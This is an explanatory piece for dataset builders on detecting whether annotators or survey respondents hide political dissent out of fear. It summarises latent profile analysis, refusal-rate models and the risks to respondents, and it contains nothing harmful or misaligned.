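A dataset builder can partly check whether fear explains a gap between emigrants' and residents' political answers by comparing the two groups on subjects that carry no risk. If they differ just as much on whether adult children should live with their parents, the political gap is weak evidence of fear. If they differ only on politics, fear is more plausible, but the gap could also exist because people emigrate for political reasons.

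### Patterns in the answers

Latent profile analysis sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers, without the researcher defining the groups beforehand. *Retrieving True Preference under Authoritarianism* (Baik and Shen, 2025) uses it to look for people who sound loyal on the most sensitive questions but critical on milder ones about the same subject. The method can use existing surveys.

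Baik and Shen applied it to a 2006 survey in Shanghai. While interviews were under way, the authorities dismissed the city's Communist Party chief, Chen Liangyu, for corruption, which some foreign media interpreted as a political purge. Agreement that it is always correct to follow the government was 67% among those interviewed before the dismissal and 83% among those interviewed afterwards. The analysis divided the respondents as follows:

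| | Before (119 people) | After (281 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent supporters | 63% | 65% |
| Consistent non-supporters | 37% | 6% |
| Supportive on some questions, critical on others | none found | 29% |

The share of supporters hardly changed, but people with mixed answers seem to have replaced most of the open critics. One would expect this if the purge made critics more careful. However, the first group is small, and Baik and Shen simplified the table from four groups before the dismissal and six after. Some of the 29% may also have had sincerely mixed opinions.

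In a simulation with known answers, the method classified 96% of 1,000 people correctly. The simulated falsifiers were honest on four questions out of six, which made them easy to find. Even then, the model gave the wrong classification a probability above 99% for 37 of the 45 people it misclassified. Baik and Shen therefore advise against using the method to judge individuals.

Like consistency tests, the method can't detect annotators who give the official answer to every question. It also needs several differently worded questions about the same subject. Baik and Shen advise against yes-or-no questions because they tend to produce only two groups, so a builder whose annotators only mark rules acceptable or unacceptable would have to collect new answers on a scale.

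### Refusals and skipped items

*On the measurement of preference falsification using nonresponse rates* (Shamaileh, 2024) shows why a low refusal rate does not rule out fear. Under mild pressure, people who are afraid to criticize an official position may decline to answer, so a high refusal rate can look like a measure of fear. Under stronger pressure, even a refusal looks disloyal, so critics profess support instead.

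In Shamaileh's model, people choose a compromise between their honest answer and the one the government wants:

answer = (d × government's answer + c × honest answer) / (d + c)

Here d is the penalty for displeasing the government and c is the discomfort of lying. Answers run from 1 (very critical) to 5 (very supportive), and a refusal counts as 3. For example, a strong critic whose honest answer is 1 and whose c is 0.3 will answer 2 (mild criticism) if d is 0.1, refuse to answer if d is 0.3, and answer 4 (mild support) if d is 0.9.

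Shamaileh simulated 2,000 states with identical private opinions. Three of them (a democracy, a mildly repressive autocracy and a highly repressive one) had the same score on an index of refusals. In the highly repressive state, nobody openly criticized the government, although 42% privately did. The result depends on governments treating refusal as disloyalty. Shamaileh accepts that refusals could be informative where governments punish only active dissent.

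Real surveys are consistent with the warning that a low refusal rate does not show that people are answering sincerely. In Uzbekistan, fewer than 2% of people declined to say how much confidence they had in the government, and fewer than 3% expressed a lack of it. In Pakistan in 2001, many people declined to answer, yet more than half of respondents openly said they had little or no confidence. The estimate that about 10% of Chinese citizens are uncomfortable revealing their attitudes to the government is based on refusals, so the true share could be higher.

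A dataset builder can record how often annotators skip each rule, and should investigate if they skip political rules much more often than other rules. If annotators never skip political rules, that could mean they are comfortable answering or that they are afraid to leave a blank.

### Risks to the people who answer

Testing sincerity means asking people for the opinions they have most reason to hide. People in the identified group face the greatest risk, because any dissent they express is recorded under their own names. If dissenting from a rule could be dangerous, the builder should leave out this group and use the existing labels as a rough comparison, even though the annotators are not a representative sample. For the most sensitive rules, it may be wise to leave out the anonymous direct question too.

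The builder can reduce the risk further by having a separate firm recruit and pay respondents and by not storing names, device details or IP addresses with the answers. Respondents should know who is paying for the survey, who will see their answers and that they can skip any question. Telling them truthfully that nobody can trace their answers also improves the test.

The law may limit what a builder can ask. Since 2004, Chinese rules have required foreign organizations to use a licensed local agency for social surveys and to obtain official approval. The authorities can therefore see the questionnaire in advance and may reject it or require changes. In the European Union, data protection law allows organizations to process an identifiable person's political opinions only on limited grounds, such as explicit consent. Baik and Shen note that designs such as list experiments are often impractical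 or too costly in authoritarian countries, which is one of their reasons for reanalysing old surveys.

Hiding individual answers does not protect the group they came from. Qi and colleagues trained a language model on average survey answers from different regions and found that an attacker with access to the model had a good chance of telling which region a set of answers came from. A finding that 40% of one town or ethnic minority secretly opposes the government could harm people who never took part, so builders should publish results only for large populations.

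The government may also want the result. Blair and colleagues describe a "dictator's dilemma" in which a government needs to know how much support it really has, but the pressure it puts on people makes them hide their views. A survey that measures hidden dissent gives the government that information, and may show it which topics to target with more propaganda or surveillance.

There is therefore a good case for not asking annotators whether they sincerely agree when the answer would not change what the builder does. A company that must follow an official framework whatever people think gains little from testing whether they like it. A builder can also stop claiming private endorsement without running a survey. If annotators were applying the official position, the builder can describe the labels as that position, which puts no one at risk.
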